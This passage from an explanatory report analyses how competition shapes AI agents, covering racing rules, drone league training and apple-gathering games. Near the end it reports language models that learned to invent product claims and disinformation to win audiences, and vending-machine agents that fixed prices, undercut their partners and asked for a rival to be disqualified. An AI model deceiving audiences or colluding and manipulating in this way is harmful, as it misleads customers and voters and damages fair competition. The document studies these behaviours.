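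The researchers ran the whole process ten times. All ten final agents stayed within the limits on contact and time off course, and three of them finished higher on average than GT Sophy. When a language model wrote the comments instead of a person, only three of the ten stayed within the limits. A few comments from a person therefore made a large difference, at least with these two models, which OpenAI has since replaced.

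These limits, which came from GT Sophy's own driving, do not depend on who was to blame, so staying within them is a modest standard of fair play. The agents raced the game's built-in drivers, so the test did not show how people would react to being passed by the agents.

In the same study, ten people who knew the game watched pairs of agents and chose the one that better fitted the one-sentence goal. They agreed with each other 78.54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them 74.14% of the time. The people were judging speed as well as sportsmanship, so the figure does not measure how often they would agree about blame for a particular crash. But it does suggest that matching one person's preferences exactly would still often mean disagreeing with another's.

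### Writing the rules as formulas

An engineer can build a rule into a planner as a *hard constraint*, a condition that every plan must meet, instead of penalising an agent during training for breaking the rule. This works well for limits on speed or distance. Rules of conduct are harder to build in because they may depend on what both cars do over several seconds. A car also either breaks such a rule or doesn't, so an ordinary optimiser can't tell whether a small change to a plan brings it closer to compliance.

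*Fair Play in the Fast Lane* turns the two rules for defenders into formulas for a simulated race between two cars. Let d be a car's distance along the track and e its sideways position, with subscript D for the defender and A for the attacker. The defender is blocking at a given moment if

d_D > d_A and |e_D − e_A| ≤ 1.8 metres,

where 1.8 metres is the width of a car. In other words, the defender is in front and the two cars overlap from side to side. The defender breaks the one-motion rule if it is not blocking at one moment, then blocking, then not blocking, then blocking again. It breaks the enough-space rule if it is not blocking at a moment when the attacker is within a car's width of the track edge and more than 1.5 metres a second faster, and then blocks later.

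In the planner's upper level, the cars take turns choosing whether to aim for a line one metre to the left or right of the centre, and a tree search looks for the best sequence of choices over the next six seconds. The lower level turns each sequence into a path for each car, keeping the cars at least 1.8 metres apart. It works out each car's best response to the others in turn until it reaches a *generalized Nash equilibrium*, in which each car's available plans depend on what the others do and no car can do better by changing only its own plan. The upper level then scores the resulting paths.

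Only the distance between the cars and the limits on their movement are hard constraints. The rules of conduct enter the defender's score as a penalty:

1.1s_D − s_A − 15F,

where s_D and s_A are the distances the two cars cover, and F is 1 if the defender breaks a rule and otherwise 0. In the main example, the attacker's top speed was 12 metres a second and the defender's was 10. Holding the attacker to the defender's speed for six seconds would therefore cost it about 12 metres, less than the penalty of 15. The penalty worked like a hard rule here because breaking it was hardly ever worthwhile. If the attacker were 3 metres a second faster, an illegal block could cost it 18 metres, and the defender might do better by cheating.

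The study tested four combinations of drivers from 50 random starting positions. The table gives the attacker's average final lead on a straight track (negative if it was still behind) and the rate at which the defender broke the rule.

| Who takes the rule into account | One-motion rule: lead | One-motion rule: violations | Enough-space rule: lead | Enough-space rule: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
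| Neither car | −2.10 m | 4% | −2.10 m | 16% |
| Both cars | 4.27 m | 0% | 1.46 m | 0% |
| Attacker only | −2.10 m | 94% | −2.10 m | 36% |
| Defender only | −2.10 m | 0% | −0.52 m | 0% |

With the one-motion rule, the attacker finished ahead on average only when both cars took the rule into account, and the same was true in a corner. If only the defender obeyed it, the attacker did not try to pass because it still expected a second block. An attacker that did not know the enough-space rule sometimes kept to its own side anyway, and the defender then had to leave it room.

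A defender that ignored the one-motion rule broke it 4% of the time against one kind of attacker and 94% of the time against the other. The first kind of attacker rarely gave it a reason to block twice. A low violation rate may therefore mean that the attackers gave up, rather than that the defender was fair.

The formulas also ignore which car moved. If the defender drives straight on while the attacker moves in behind it, pulls out, and moves in behind it again, the formula counts the defender as going from not blocking to blocking twice, which breaks the one-motion rule even though the defender never steered. The simulated attacker had nothing to gain from getting the defender penalised, but an attacker would have a reason to try this in a league that used the formula to give penalties automatically. Both rules also apply only to the defender, so only the distance constraint restrains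 an attacker that dives recklessly for a gap.

### Training, planning and stewarding

A designer can discourage an agent's bad conduct during training or restrict it during planning, and stewards can punish it afterwards. The table compares these approaches on the problems that GT Sophy's researchers encountered.

| | Unclear blame | Loopholes | A rival that exploits politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
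| Penalties in the reward | A penalty for every contact avoids the question but also punishes the victim | Training may find contact that the formula misses | A large penalty teaches the agent to give way, while a small one lets it hold its line |
| Hard constraints | The designer must settle blame in advance | The planner may use any move that the constraint does not exclude | A rival can move towards the agent and force it to yield |
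| Stewards' penalties | Judges can consider context, but may disagree | Judges can punish a new trick when they first see it | Judges can punish the rival, though often after the agent has lost the place |

Hard constraints work well for rules that are easy to measure and that a car should almost never break, such as keeping a minimum distance. They work poorly for deciding who should yield, because either car can make room, as in the races that Pustilnik and colleagues simulated. A constraint can also become impossible to meet when a rival brakes without warning, so the planner needs a way to choose the least bad option.

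A small penalty for any contact, plus larger penalties for clear offences, is a reasonable compromise for a learned agent. It penalises every kind of contact without requiring the designer to find a general rule for assigning blame. However, it does not cover dangerous moves without contact. A designer could add a penalty for leaving a rival too little space, but the history of GT Sophy suggests that the agent would learn to exploit the limits of that rule too, so people would still need to watch it race.

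Stewards cope best with unclear cases, but their penalties discourage a foul only if it costs more than it gains. Suppose a foul gains T seconds, the penalty costs P seconds, and the stewards give the penalty with probability q. The foul pays on average when

T > qP.

A foul that gains three seconds and brings a four-second penalty 60% of the time still gains 0.6 seconds on average, because the average penalty is 2.4 seconds. A planner could make this calculation during a race if its designer included the penalty in its objective. GT Sophy could not, because neither its listed inputs nor its reward included stewards' penalties. The stewards' decisions could affect its driving only through the people who trained and selected it.

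But unlike the other methods, stewards can act against the rival. A penalty in an agent's reward or a constraint in its planner restrains only that agent. In the simulated races, an attacker that relied on the one-motion rule gained nothing against a defender that ignored it, and the attacker could not have fixed this by driving more considerately.

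## How competition makes racing agents aggressive, timid or careful

A foul benefits a driver when its average gain exceeds the average penalty, and a driver can weigh a fair but risky pass in the same way. Suppose first place earns 10 points, second place earns 8 and a crash earns nothing. A driver in second place gets one chance to pass, which will either succeed or end in a crash. If the chance of success is p, trying to pass earns 10p points on average, while staying in second earns 8, so the driver should try only if p is above 80%. If only first place counts, staying in second is worth nothing, and the driver should try even if the chance of success is small.

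Waiting can be worth more than the points for second place. If the driver expects a 50% chance of a completely safe pass later in the race, waiting is worth 9 points on average, so the risky pass needs a 90% chance of success to match it.

A driver's position also affects how much risk is worth taking. GT Sophy's 2021 matches against human players awarded 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for first through eighth place. If a crash always drops a car to last, a driver in second place needs a 78% chance of success to justify trying to pass, and a driver in seventh needs 50%. The driver in last place can't lose points by trying. GT Sophy's reward had no term for finishing position, so these points could affect its driving only indirectly. Wurman and colleagues used them to score trial races between candidate policies before choosing which ones to enter.

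### Two cars that press or yield

The driver in these examples treats the chance of a crash as fixed, but that chance depends partly on whether the other car makes room. Suppose two cars reach a corner that has space for only one, and each must either press on or yield. The table lists the row car's payoff first and the column car's second, and C is the loss from a crash.

| | Other car presses | Other car yields |
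|---|---|---|
| Car presses | −C, −C | +1, −1 |
| Car yields | −1, +1 | 0, 0 |

If the other car presses with probability q, pressing is worth

(1 − q) − Cq

on average, and yielding is worth −q. The two are equal when q = 1/C. In the mixed equilibrium, each car therefore presses with probability 1/C, and they crash in 1/C² of their meetings.

When each car loses 10 in a crash, each presses 10% of the time and 1% of meetings end in a crash. When each loses only 2, each presses 50% of the time and 25% of meetings end in a crash. The loss per crash is a fifth as large, but crashes are 25 times as common, so each car's average loss from crashing rises from 0.1 to 0.5 per meeting, and both cars end up worse off.

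If C is below 1, crashing is a smaller loss than yielding, so both cars should always press, and they will always crash. A race in which only first place counts is close to this case, because a car that yields the lead for good loses as much as one that crashes.

The game also has two equilibria without crashes, in which one car always presses and the other always yields. As in the cooperative game between the miniature cars, both players must expect the same equilibrium.

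A learning agent need not find any of these equilibria, since it adapts to the rivals it meets in training. Its best response is to press if they press with probability below 1/C and to yield if they press with probability above it. With a crash penalty of C = 10, an agent should always press against rivals that press 5% of the time and always yield to rivals that press 30% of the time. An agent trained against the first group would look aggressive and one trained against the second would look timid, even though both had the same reward function.

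### Training opponents

Sony's researchers observed something similar in Gran Turismo when they trained five agents from scratch against each of three populations of opponents. The first contained only the game's built-in drivers, and the second contained earlier agents that were prone to cause accidents. The third combined built-in drivers with well-behaved earlier agents, the same mixture that the October 2021 version of GT Sophy had trained with. The researchers then tested each agent against the October GT Sophy in the same team races they had used for the versions without collision penalties, again measuring team score and questionable collisions.

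The agents trained with the mixture did best on both measures. Those trained only against built-in drivers had middling scores and caused many collisions. Those trained against aggressive agents avoided other cars and were not very competitive. Sony AI calls this a kind of "learned helplessness", because the agents had learned that being near another car usually led to a collision.

Rough opponents produced timid agents rather than tough ones, as the press-or-yield game predicts when rivals press often. Keeping away was probably sensible in training, but against the October GT Sophy, which raced fairly cleanly, it lost places without any benefit. A race against the aggressive agents themselves might have ranked the three groups differently, since caution would have been more useful there.

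It is harder to tell why the agents trained with built-in drivers collided. Wurman and colleagues write that these agents learned to be too aggressive. Sony AI blames a lack of variety, which it says left the agents unable to handle any other kind of opponent. Collision counts can't distinguish aggression from clumsiness, and both may have contributed.

An agent that races only against copies of itself has a similar problem, because it never learns to allow for a human player who brakes slightly early. Suppose both cars slow at 20 metres per second squared, and the car ahead starts to brake 0.2 seconds before the follower expects. Unless the follower reacts, it closes an extra 4 metres per second faster and gains an extra 8 metres over two seconds of braking, enough to hit a car that was one length ahead.

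Self-play works better in board games partly because they are zero-sum. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent, as the attacker's mix did in the covering game. In a general-sum game, it doesn't. In the press-or-yield game with a crash cost of 10, a car that presses 10% of the time loses an average of 0.1 per meeting against a rival that does the same, but 1.9 against one that always presses. An agent that has learned to race well against copies of itself may therefore do very badly against an opponent that makes different choices.

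### League play

*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure for simple self-play, in which one agent's policy stays frozen while the other adapts to it, and then they swap roles. Even in zero-sum games, each agent may fit its play too closely to the current opponent and forget how to beat earlier ones. In the covering game, for example, the two drivers could cycle through the same tactics without improving.

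*Fictitious self-play* reduces this problem by keeping old policies as opponents. As *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains, the agent trains against an even mixture of all its previous versions, so it can't safely forget how to race any of them. But many old versions are weak, and racing them teaches the agent little. *Prioritised* fictitious self-play instead chooses an old version with a probability proportional to f(x), where x is the agent's chance of beating it. Setting f(x) = (1 − x)² favours the hardest opponents, and f(x) = x(1 − x) favours those at about the agent's own level.

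Suppose an agent beats three old versions 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. With the function that favours hard opponents, it would face the strongest version in about 76% of races and the weakest in about 1%. With the function that favours equals, it would face the middle version in about 58% of races and each of the others in 21%.

These methods still draw every opponent from one agent's history, so the opponents may all share a blind spot. League play adds opponents with other histories or aims. *AlphaStar*, a program that beat professional players of the strategy game StarCraft II, trained in a league with three kinds of agent, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The main agents were trained to play well against all kinds of opponents. Main exploiters trained only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses, and league exploiters trained against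 every policy in the pool. Training this way took much more computation.

### Four drones and one gate

Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a smaller league to train racing drones. The drones weighed 220 grams and flew three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates, each 1.5 metres square. They trained entirely in simulation, then flew in a real hall at up to 22 metres a second.

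Each drone received its own position, velocity and orientation, the location of the next gates, and the relative position and velocity of every rival. Its network had a memory, so it could in principle learn during a race how a particular rival behaved, but Geles and colleagues did not test whether it did.

In three-quarters of the training iterations, the drone raced against saved versions of itself. The program saved a version every 100 iterations, about 55 in total, and chose the kth oldest version with a probability proportional to k^0.9. By the end of training, it was about 37 times as likely to choose the newest version as the oldest. In the remaining iterations, the opponents came from a fixed pool of 20 policies. Four of these had trained alone and ignored other drones. The other 16 were saved at various stages while four agents trained together.

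The drone learned to fly the course before it learned to race. At first its opponents were invisible and could not hit it, and the gates were twice their normal size. Once it could fly the course quickly, the opponents became visible and solid. The simulation also included the air that drones push downward, which can disturb a drone flying below.

Geles and colleagues compared league play with three other training methods: training a drone alone, training four drones together with a separate network for each, and using fictitious self-play without the fixed pool. They took four policies from each method, plus four from a version of league play with a simpler network, and formed 1,000 combinations of opponents. Each combination raced 64 times with different starting positions, for a total of 64,000 simulated four-drone races.

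They measured safety mainly by race completion, the share of the 21 gates a drone passed before a crash ended its run. They also raced each policy against copies of itself. The table gives both sets of results.

| Training | Average lap in mixed races | Conduct in mixed races | Four copies racing one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4.93 s | Highest crash rate; failed to finish most races | 85% chance of a collision at the first gate |
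| Four together | 5.02 s | Fewer collisions than when trained alone, but poor against unfamiliar rivals | About 60% completion |
| Fictitious self-play | 5.06 s | About 80% completion | About 90% completion |
| League play | 4.96 s | Highest completion | About 90% completion |

The drones that trained alone collided so often because they could not see their rivals. Four copies start at equal distances from the first gate and aim for the same fast line through it, so they usually meet there.

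The drones that had trained together almost never collided when they raced their original partners, because each had settled on a line that fitted with the others. But when a policy raced copies of itself, every drone tried to take the same line, and completion fell to about 60%. This resembles the crash-free equilibria in the press-or-yield game, where each car must know whether to press or yield. The drones had learned roles that worked with particular partners, but not how to deal with other drones in general.

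League-trained drones were only 0.03 seconds a lap slower than drones trained alone. Drones trained by fictitious self-play were slower and less safe than the league-trained drones in the mixed races. This comparison somewhat favours league play, because some rivals in the mixed races had trained alone or together, and the league-trained drones had practised against both kinds.

The races between copies do not have this bias. With more than four drones, league-trained policies completed more of the race than those from fictitious self-play, although both had trained in groups of four. With eight drones, league-trained policies completed 56% of the race, or about 12 of the 21 gates. Averaged over races with one to eight copies, the crash rate was 23.30% for league-trained policies and 77.99% for policies trained alone. This is a reduction of about 70%, though Geles and colleagues describe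 it as over 50%.

Some of the safety came from the network's attention encoder, which let it handle any number of rivals in any order. Without it, league-trained drones hit gates more often than they hit one another, and performed worse than drones that had never encountered a rival.

The policies trained alone also won the mixed races most often. They flew the fastest laps and never gave way, so they either finished near the front or crashed. League-trained policies rarely came last and finished more consistently near the front. Geles and colleagues accept that the reckless policy may be the better choice if only first place matters.

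The blind drones probably won some of these races because their rivals moved aside. In the press-or-yield game, a car that always presses does well as long as most others yield. In the races between copies, where every drone pressed, most collided at the first gate. But these drones had no information about where their rivals were and would have flown the same line through an empty course, so they were not aggressive in the sense of imposing a risk to gain a place.

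### How the reward paid for safety

Geles and colleagues conclude that competitive training can teach safe conduct "without explicit safety constraints". No hard constraint kept the drones apart, but the reward function penalised them for getting too close and for colliding. At each step, a fiftieth of a second, the reward was

progress − rotation penalty − proximity penalty + ranking reward.

Progress was the reduction in distance to the next gate, in metres. The rotation penalty discouraged violent turning. The proximity penalty applied when the nearest rival was less than 20 centimetres away, and was equal to

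(0.01v + 1) × e^(−7δ), with δ = (d − 0.1)/0.1,

where v is the drone's speed in metres a second and d is the distance to the rival in metres. The simulation counted a distance of 10 centimetres as a collision.

A drone flying straight at a gate at 20 metres a second gets a progress reward of 0.4 per step. The proximity penalty is only 0.001 when a rival is 20 centimetres away and 0.036 at 15 centimetres. It exceeds the progress reward only when the drone is within about 2 centimetres of a collision. The penalty directly discourages flying close to a rival, but only very weakly until contact is near.

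Colliding with another drone brought a further penalty of 1, plus an amount that grew with speed. If that amount is 0.01 times the speed, as in the proximity term, the total penalty at 20 metres a second is 1.2. Nine out of ten collisions also ended the run.

A drone that crashed lost much more reward because its run ended than because of the penalty. A drone that laps in 4.96 seconds averages about 15 metres a second and receives a progress reward of roughly 0.3 per step. With a discount factor of 0.985 per step, the future progress reward at any moment was worth about 0.3/(1 − 0.985), or 20. By this rough calculation, more than nine-tenths of the reward lost in a crash was for progress that the drone could no longer make. A drone training alone would lose the same amount by hitting a gate.

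The reward for competing was small by comparison. In a race of four, the leader received 0.01 per step, and each place further back reduced this by 0.0025. Gaining and keeping one place was therefore worth about 0.0025/(1 − 0.985), or 0.17. If a crash reduces the total reward by about 21, the ranking reward alone justifies a pass only when the risk of a crash is below 0.8%. A pass that also let the drone fly faster would justify a larger risk.

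Competition can mean having an incentive to finish ahead, or sharing a course with others that need the same space. The drones had a strong incentive to keep flying and a weak one to beat their rivals. Racing against rivals gave them practice at dealing with other drones. A drone that trains alone never loses future reward because another drone cuts across its path, so it never learns to prevent this. The experiment is good evidence that training among varied rivals makes drones safer, but little evidence that a stronger incentive to win would.

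Geles and colleagues varied one part of the incentives, the coefficient that multiplies speed in the penalties for proximity and collision. Lower values made the drones faster and less safe, while higher values made them safer and slower. At the chosen value of 0.01, four copies completed over 89% of the race on average. Designers could therefore increase safety directly by raising the coefficient. Setting it to zero would still leave most of both penalties in place, because the constant part would remain. The researchers did not test league play without these penalties or with a larger ranking reward. Either test would provide more evidence about whether competition itself produces safety.

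The best evidence from the drone experiments is the comparison between training methods. The methods with several drones apparently used the same reward, so the reward cannot explain why league play did better than fictitious self-play or joint training. The variety of opponents can probably explain the difference. However, the fixed pool had no exploiters like those in AlphaStar's league, so no opponent had trained to take advantage of a drone that gives way. Drones that never gave way won many races, which suggests that such an exploiter could succeed.

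Geles and colleagues also looked for signs of anticipation in the network that estimated future reward during training. They took a moment from a real overtake and changed the drone's position while keeping its rivals fixed. The estimate was lower both near the rivals and ahead of them, along their projected paths. This shows that the network had learned to avoid more than a rival's current position. But it received each rival's velocity, so it could have produced this pattern just by projecting their paths a short way ahead. The drones rarely overtook each other in the real races because they all flew at nearly the same speed, so the safety figures reflect crowded flying more than contested passes.

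A separate experiment shows that a drone may overtake without trying to win, which a spectator could mistake for rivalry. Two drones flew in circles, one of them half a metre above and slightly ahead of the other. The reward was for holding 2.5 metres a second and did not favour being in front. When the lower drone had trained with simulated air disturbance, it sped up and moved ahead of the upper one to escape the downwash. When trained without it, the lower drone stayed near or behind the upper one and had more trouble holding its height.

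### One human pilot

The league-trained policy also raced Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss national drone racing champion. Both flew identical drones. The table covers all the real flights and counts each drone in each race as one run.

| Race | Pilot | Runs | Average completion | Best first lap | Best finishing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Policy | 13 | 100% | 5.540 s | 16.065 s |
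| Alone | Schaepper | 10 | 100% | 6.627 s | 17.109 s |
| Two policies | Policy | 6 | 100% | 5.651 s | 16.308 s |
| Three policies | Policy | 9 | 100% | 5.624 s | 16.167 s |
| Four policies | Policy | 12 | 90.87% | 6.079 s | 16.811 s |
| One policy against Schaepper | Policy | 5 | 100% | 5.763 s | 16.280 s |
| One policy against Schaepper | Schaepper | 5 | 53.33% | 6.056 s | 17.087 s |
| Three policies against Schaepper | Policy | 12 | 91.67% | 5.998 s | 16.639 s |
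| Three policies against Schaepper | Schaepper | 4 | 58.33% | 6.554 s | 25.776 s |

The policy finished ahead of Schaepper in every race except a four-drone race in which two of the autonomous drones collided and he came second. His drone and the policy's made contact in mid-air in one of the five duels, but his drone had no contact with the autonomous drones in the races against three of them.

Schaepper never crashed when flying alone, but in the five duels he passed only 56 of 105 gates. Geles and colleagues conclude that competitive pressure led him to take more risks, while the policy kept the same safety margins whether it was ahead or behind. His times partly support this, since his best first lap in the duels was more than half a second faster than his best alone. He also told the researchers that falling behind at the start often forces a pilot to fly riskier lines to catch up.

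His crashes may have other explanations. Schaepper flew using video from his drone's camera, so he could not see a rival behind or beside him, while the policy received the positions and velocities of all the drones from 42 cameras around the hall. Schaepper said that groups of drones flying close together made the race more mentally demanding and passes harder to plan. He may have crashed because he had too much to watch, rather than because he chose to take more risk. Giving the policy only a camera view, or giving the human pilot better information about nearby drones, would help separate these explanations.

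Geles and colleagues argue that Schaepper and the policy were well matched in pace. In longer sessions, timed from the first gate with the drone already at speed, Schaepper's best lap was 5.19 seconds and the policy's was 5.10. But from a standing start, his best solo first lap was more than a second slower than the policy's. He usually trailed from the beginning, and the policy rarely had to chase him. The races therefore provide much more evidence about how a human races behind a machine than about the reverse. The researchers publish no separate safety figures for leading and trailing drones.

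The 53.33% also comes from only five duels, and the mid-air contact may have spoiled one of them. The gap between Schaepper's solo flights and his races is large enough to take seriously for these flights, but one pilot can't show how human pilots generally behave, especially against an opponent this fast.

Even if Schaepper did take more risks, the incentives may explain this better than any general difference between humans and machines. If he cared mainly about winning, a risky line made sense once he was behind a faster rival. The policy had no such incentive, because each place was worth the same small amount wherever the drone was in the race. Pasumarti and colleagues trained drones with larger rewards for being first, and those drones did fly faster when a rival was still in the race. A learned policy can respond to competitive pressure if its reward makes winning valuable enough.

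### When each outcome appears

A designer can make the same agent drive boldly or cautiously. In *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026) trained an agent for Gran Turismo 7 whose behaviour a user can adjust after training. Two numbers set the size of a penalty zone around other cars. The agent receives these numbers as inputs and practises with many values, so it learns how to drive for each. Changing them makes the agent appear more or less aggressive without changing its network. Other settings control how strongly it tries to overtake or defend.

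Agents are likely to drive aggressively when the reward for passing is large and the penalty for contact is small. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* describes an experiment in which a program learned reward weights from people's judgements of which recorded drives were more aggressive or more timid. The usual reward gave overtaking and collisions a weight of 0.5 each, while the aggressive version gave overtaking 2.7 and collisions almost nothing. Agents trained with the aggressive version started last in simulated races against 19 built-in drivers. They collided and left the track significantly more often than agents trained with the usual reward, but did not finish significantly higher. The time they lost by hitting other cars and running wide probably cancelled what they gained by driving boldly.

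Agents become timid when the penalty for contact is large compared with the reward for a pass. In the same study, the timid version's reward gave overtaking no weight and collisions a weight of 2.4. Its agents had fewer collisions, attempted fewer passes and finished lower than agents with the usual reward. The researchers picked the policies that best displayed each intended style, so the contrast may be larger than training alone would produce. GT Sophy's history with collision penalties also suggests that large penalties make agents timid. An agent can also become timid without a change in its reward if most of its training opponents are likely to hit it.

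To learn careful racing, an agent needs to train against some reckless opponents, but probably not too many. The GT Sophy agents that trained against accident-prone rivals became timid. In the drone league, a quarter of the training iterations used the fixed pool, and a fifth of the policies in that pool ignored other drones. If the program drew evenly from the pool, these reckless policies made up about 5% of the opponents. The drones learned to avoid them and lost almost no speed. The vehicles and rewards differed, so this comparison only suggests that the proportion of reckless opponents matters. An experiment could test this by keeping the reward fixed and gradually raising that proportion until the agent stops trying to pass.

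The agent also needs enough information and skill to act on what it has learned, as the drones without the attention encoder showed. Even then, it may stop racing carefully when conditions change. Four drones that had trained together stopped avoiding one another when they lost their usual partners. The league-trained drones had trained in races with at most four competitors, and they passed little more than half the gates when eight of them raced.

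## Competitive pressure on AI agents outside racing

The racing drones that learned to fly carefully among rivals lost most of their future reward whenever they crashed. In many other contests, an agent can harm a rival, or someone outside the contest, without being penalized. Researchers have set AI agents to compete for food in a simple video game, for the approval of customers and voters, and for sales from vending machines. Readers can tell whether rivalry caused the harm these researchers observed only if they know what each agent was rewarded for and how it behaved under at least one other condition.

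### Fighting over apples

In an early experiment, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind built a game called Gathering, in which two agents move around a grid collecting apples (*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, 2017). Each apple is worth 1 point and grows back after a set number of frames. An agent can also fire a beam ahead of it, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Shooting doesn't change an agent's score, so the only reason to shoot is to have the apples to oneself. Each agent had its own network and treated the other as part of the environment.

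Leibo and colleagues measured aggressiveness as the number of times an agent fired divided by the time both agents were on the grid. They varied how fast the apples grew back and how long a hit agent stayed out, and trained agents for 40 million steps under each setting. Agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or removals were long, firing more than they did under the opposite conditions.

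A rough calculation shows why. Let m be the most apples one agent can collect per frame, and r the number that grow back per frame. Two agents sharing the grid get min(m, r/2) each, and an agent alone gets min(m, r). Removing the rival for N frames therefore gains

N × [min(m, r) − min(m, r/2)]

apples, less whatever the agent could have collected while taking aim. With m = 0.2 and N = 50, this gain is 2.5 apples when r = 0.1 and zero when r = 0.4. When apples are plentiful, the rival takes nothing that the agent could have collected anyway.

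These agents had a competitiveness of λ = 0, as defined earlier for racing, meaning that their reward did not include the rival's score. They still learned to attack because the rival was eating apples they could have eaten.

Agents with larger networks, and so more capacity to learn, also fired more often. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of shooting. An agent can collect apples almost without regard to the other agent, but to shoot it has to learn to aim at a moving target. An agent with a small network may therefore be peaceful only because it has not learned to aim. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves earned more by catching their prey together, and agents with larger networks hunted alone less often because cooperation was the harder skill. Scarcity still matters, since it made shooting worth learning and changed the behaviour of agents whose networks were the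 same size.

The beam count has a further weakness as a measure of aggression. Agents trained on a larger store of past experience fired less, apparently because both agents got better at dodging. The count also includes misses, so an agent that removes its rival with two shots scores lower than a less accurate one that needs ten.

Leibo and colleagues also paired aggressive policies with peaceful ones and recorded the scores. Most of the settings that posed a dilemma were a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each agent does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither attacked. Two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, while an agent that never fired had none. An aggressive opponent therefore gives an agent a reason to shoot back in Gathering, but a reason to yield in the press-or-yield game.

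Later researchers have used Gathering and similar games mostly to test remedies. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) used it to evaluate a way of training agents to cooperate, again counting frequent shooting as the uncooperative choice. But in some apple games, shooting can help conserve the apples. In the version used by *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021), a patch of apples never grows back once the players have stripped it, and shooting a player there can ease the pressure on the apples by temporarily reducing the number of players eating them. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), which has language models write the agents' policies, aggression in Gathering wastes time and lowers the total harvest. A count of shots therefore doesn't distinguish greedy shooting from shooting that conserves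 apples.

### Winning an audience

Language-model agents can also compete by persuading people, and *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training them to win over an audience makes them lie. The study used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and three tasks: writing a sales pitch from a product description, a campaign statement from a candidate's biography, and a social media post from a news article. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different life stories, each of whom read two messages and chose one.

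El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In *rejection fine-tuning*, a model wrote two messages and trained on the one that most of the audience preferred. In *text feedback*, it also learned to predict what the audience members thought of both messages. They compared each trained model with the same model before training, using 1,024 unseen test items per task. GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content. The table gives some of the text feedback results, with the gain measured in percentage points above a 50% split against the untrained model.

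| Model and task | Gain in win rate | Content counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.52 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, sales | 5.93 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.04 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Llama, elections | 4.87 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.51 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media | 2.43 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

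Harmful content became more frequent in 18 of El and Zou's 20 comparisons, which covered both training methods and all five kinds of it that they counted. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), about the same margin as in the simulated audience.

The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look steeper and neater than it was. It reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. The increase is real, but nearly all posts still contained no disinformation. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although these come from different training methods. The method that gained 6.3% raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. For elections, the abstract pairs a gain in votes from Llama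 with a rise in disinformation from Qwen.

The detector adds some uncertainty because people checked only 20 of its verdicts for each kind of content, ten positive and ten negative. If only about 1% of pitches misrepresent the product, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about half of the flags, and ten negative examples are far too few to rule out such a rate. False alarms should affect the trained and untrained models alike, unless training produced a livelier style that set off the detector more often.

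El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by life stories. The gains in success were similar or larger, but harmful content rose in only 13 of 20 comparisons. Populist rhetoric and misrepresentation still increased on average, while election disinformation did not change. Optimising for an audience therefore leads to deception only in some cases, depending on what the audience rewards.

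The audience in this experiment was easy to mislead because it saw only the two messages. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, a detail missing from the product description, and no customer could check the claim. Training rewarded only approval, and inventing a detail carried no risk of a penalty, so training favoured invented details that raised approval even slightly. According to El and Zou, the models lied even though they were instructed to stay truthful.

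It is less clear that competition was responsible. A model writing a pitch saw the product description but not the rival pitch, and in training the rival pitch was another of its own drafts. A single seller paid for each sale would have much the same reason to exaggerate. El and Zou could test this by training a model on ratings of one message at a time, or by also showing the audience the product description.

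### Rival vending machines

The company Andon Labs has language models run simulated businesses against each other. In the solo version, *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with 500 dollars and a vending machine, then finds suppliers, sets prices and answers complaints for a simulated year. Its score is its final bank balance. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

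The prompt tells the model to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance. A model could reasonably read this as permission to use underhanded tactics, so greedy behaviour in the simulation partly comes from following instructions. But the models also came up with several specific tricks that the prompt does not suggest. The table summarises three contests from 2026.

| Models | Games | Price-fixing | Outcome |
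|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 (June) | 5 | Fable 5 proposed every agreement. Opus 4.8 accepted some and GPT-5.5 none. | Fable 5 finished last |
| Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 (July) | 6 | Opus 5 proposed or joined agreements in every game | Sol about $7,400, Opus 5 about $7,000, Kimi K3 about $3,200 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 (September) | 4 | None | GPT-6 Sol $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094, Grok 4.7 $7,930 |

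Inc. Russia, a business news site, describes one price agreement from the July contest. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 a bottle for drinks that cost $1.50 to buy. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it matched the new price the next day. Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, gives the contest's final balances.

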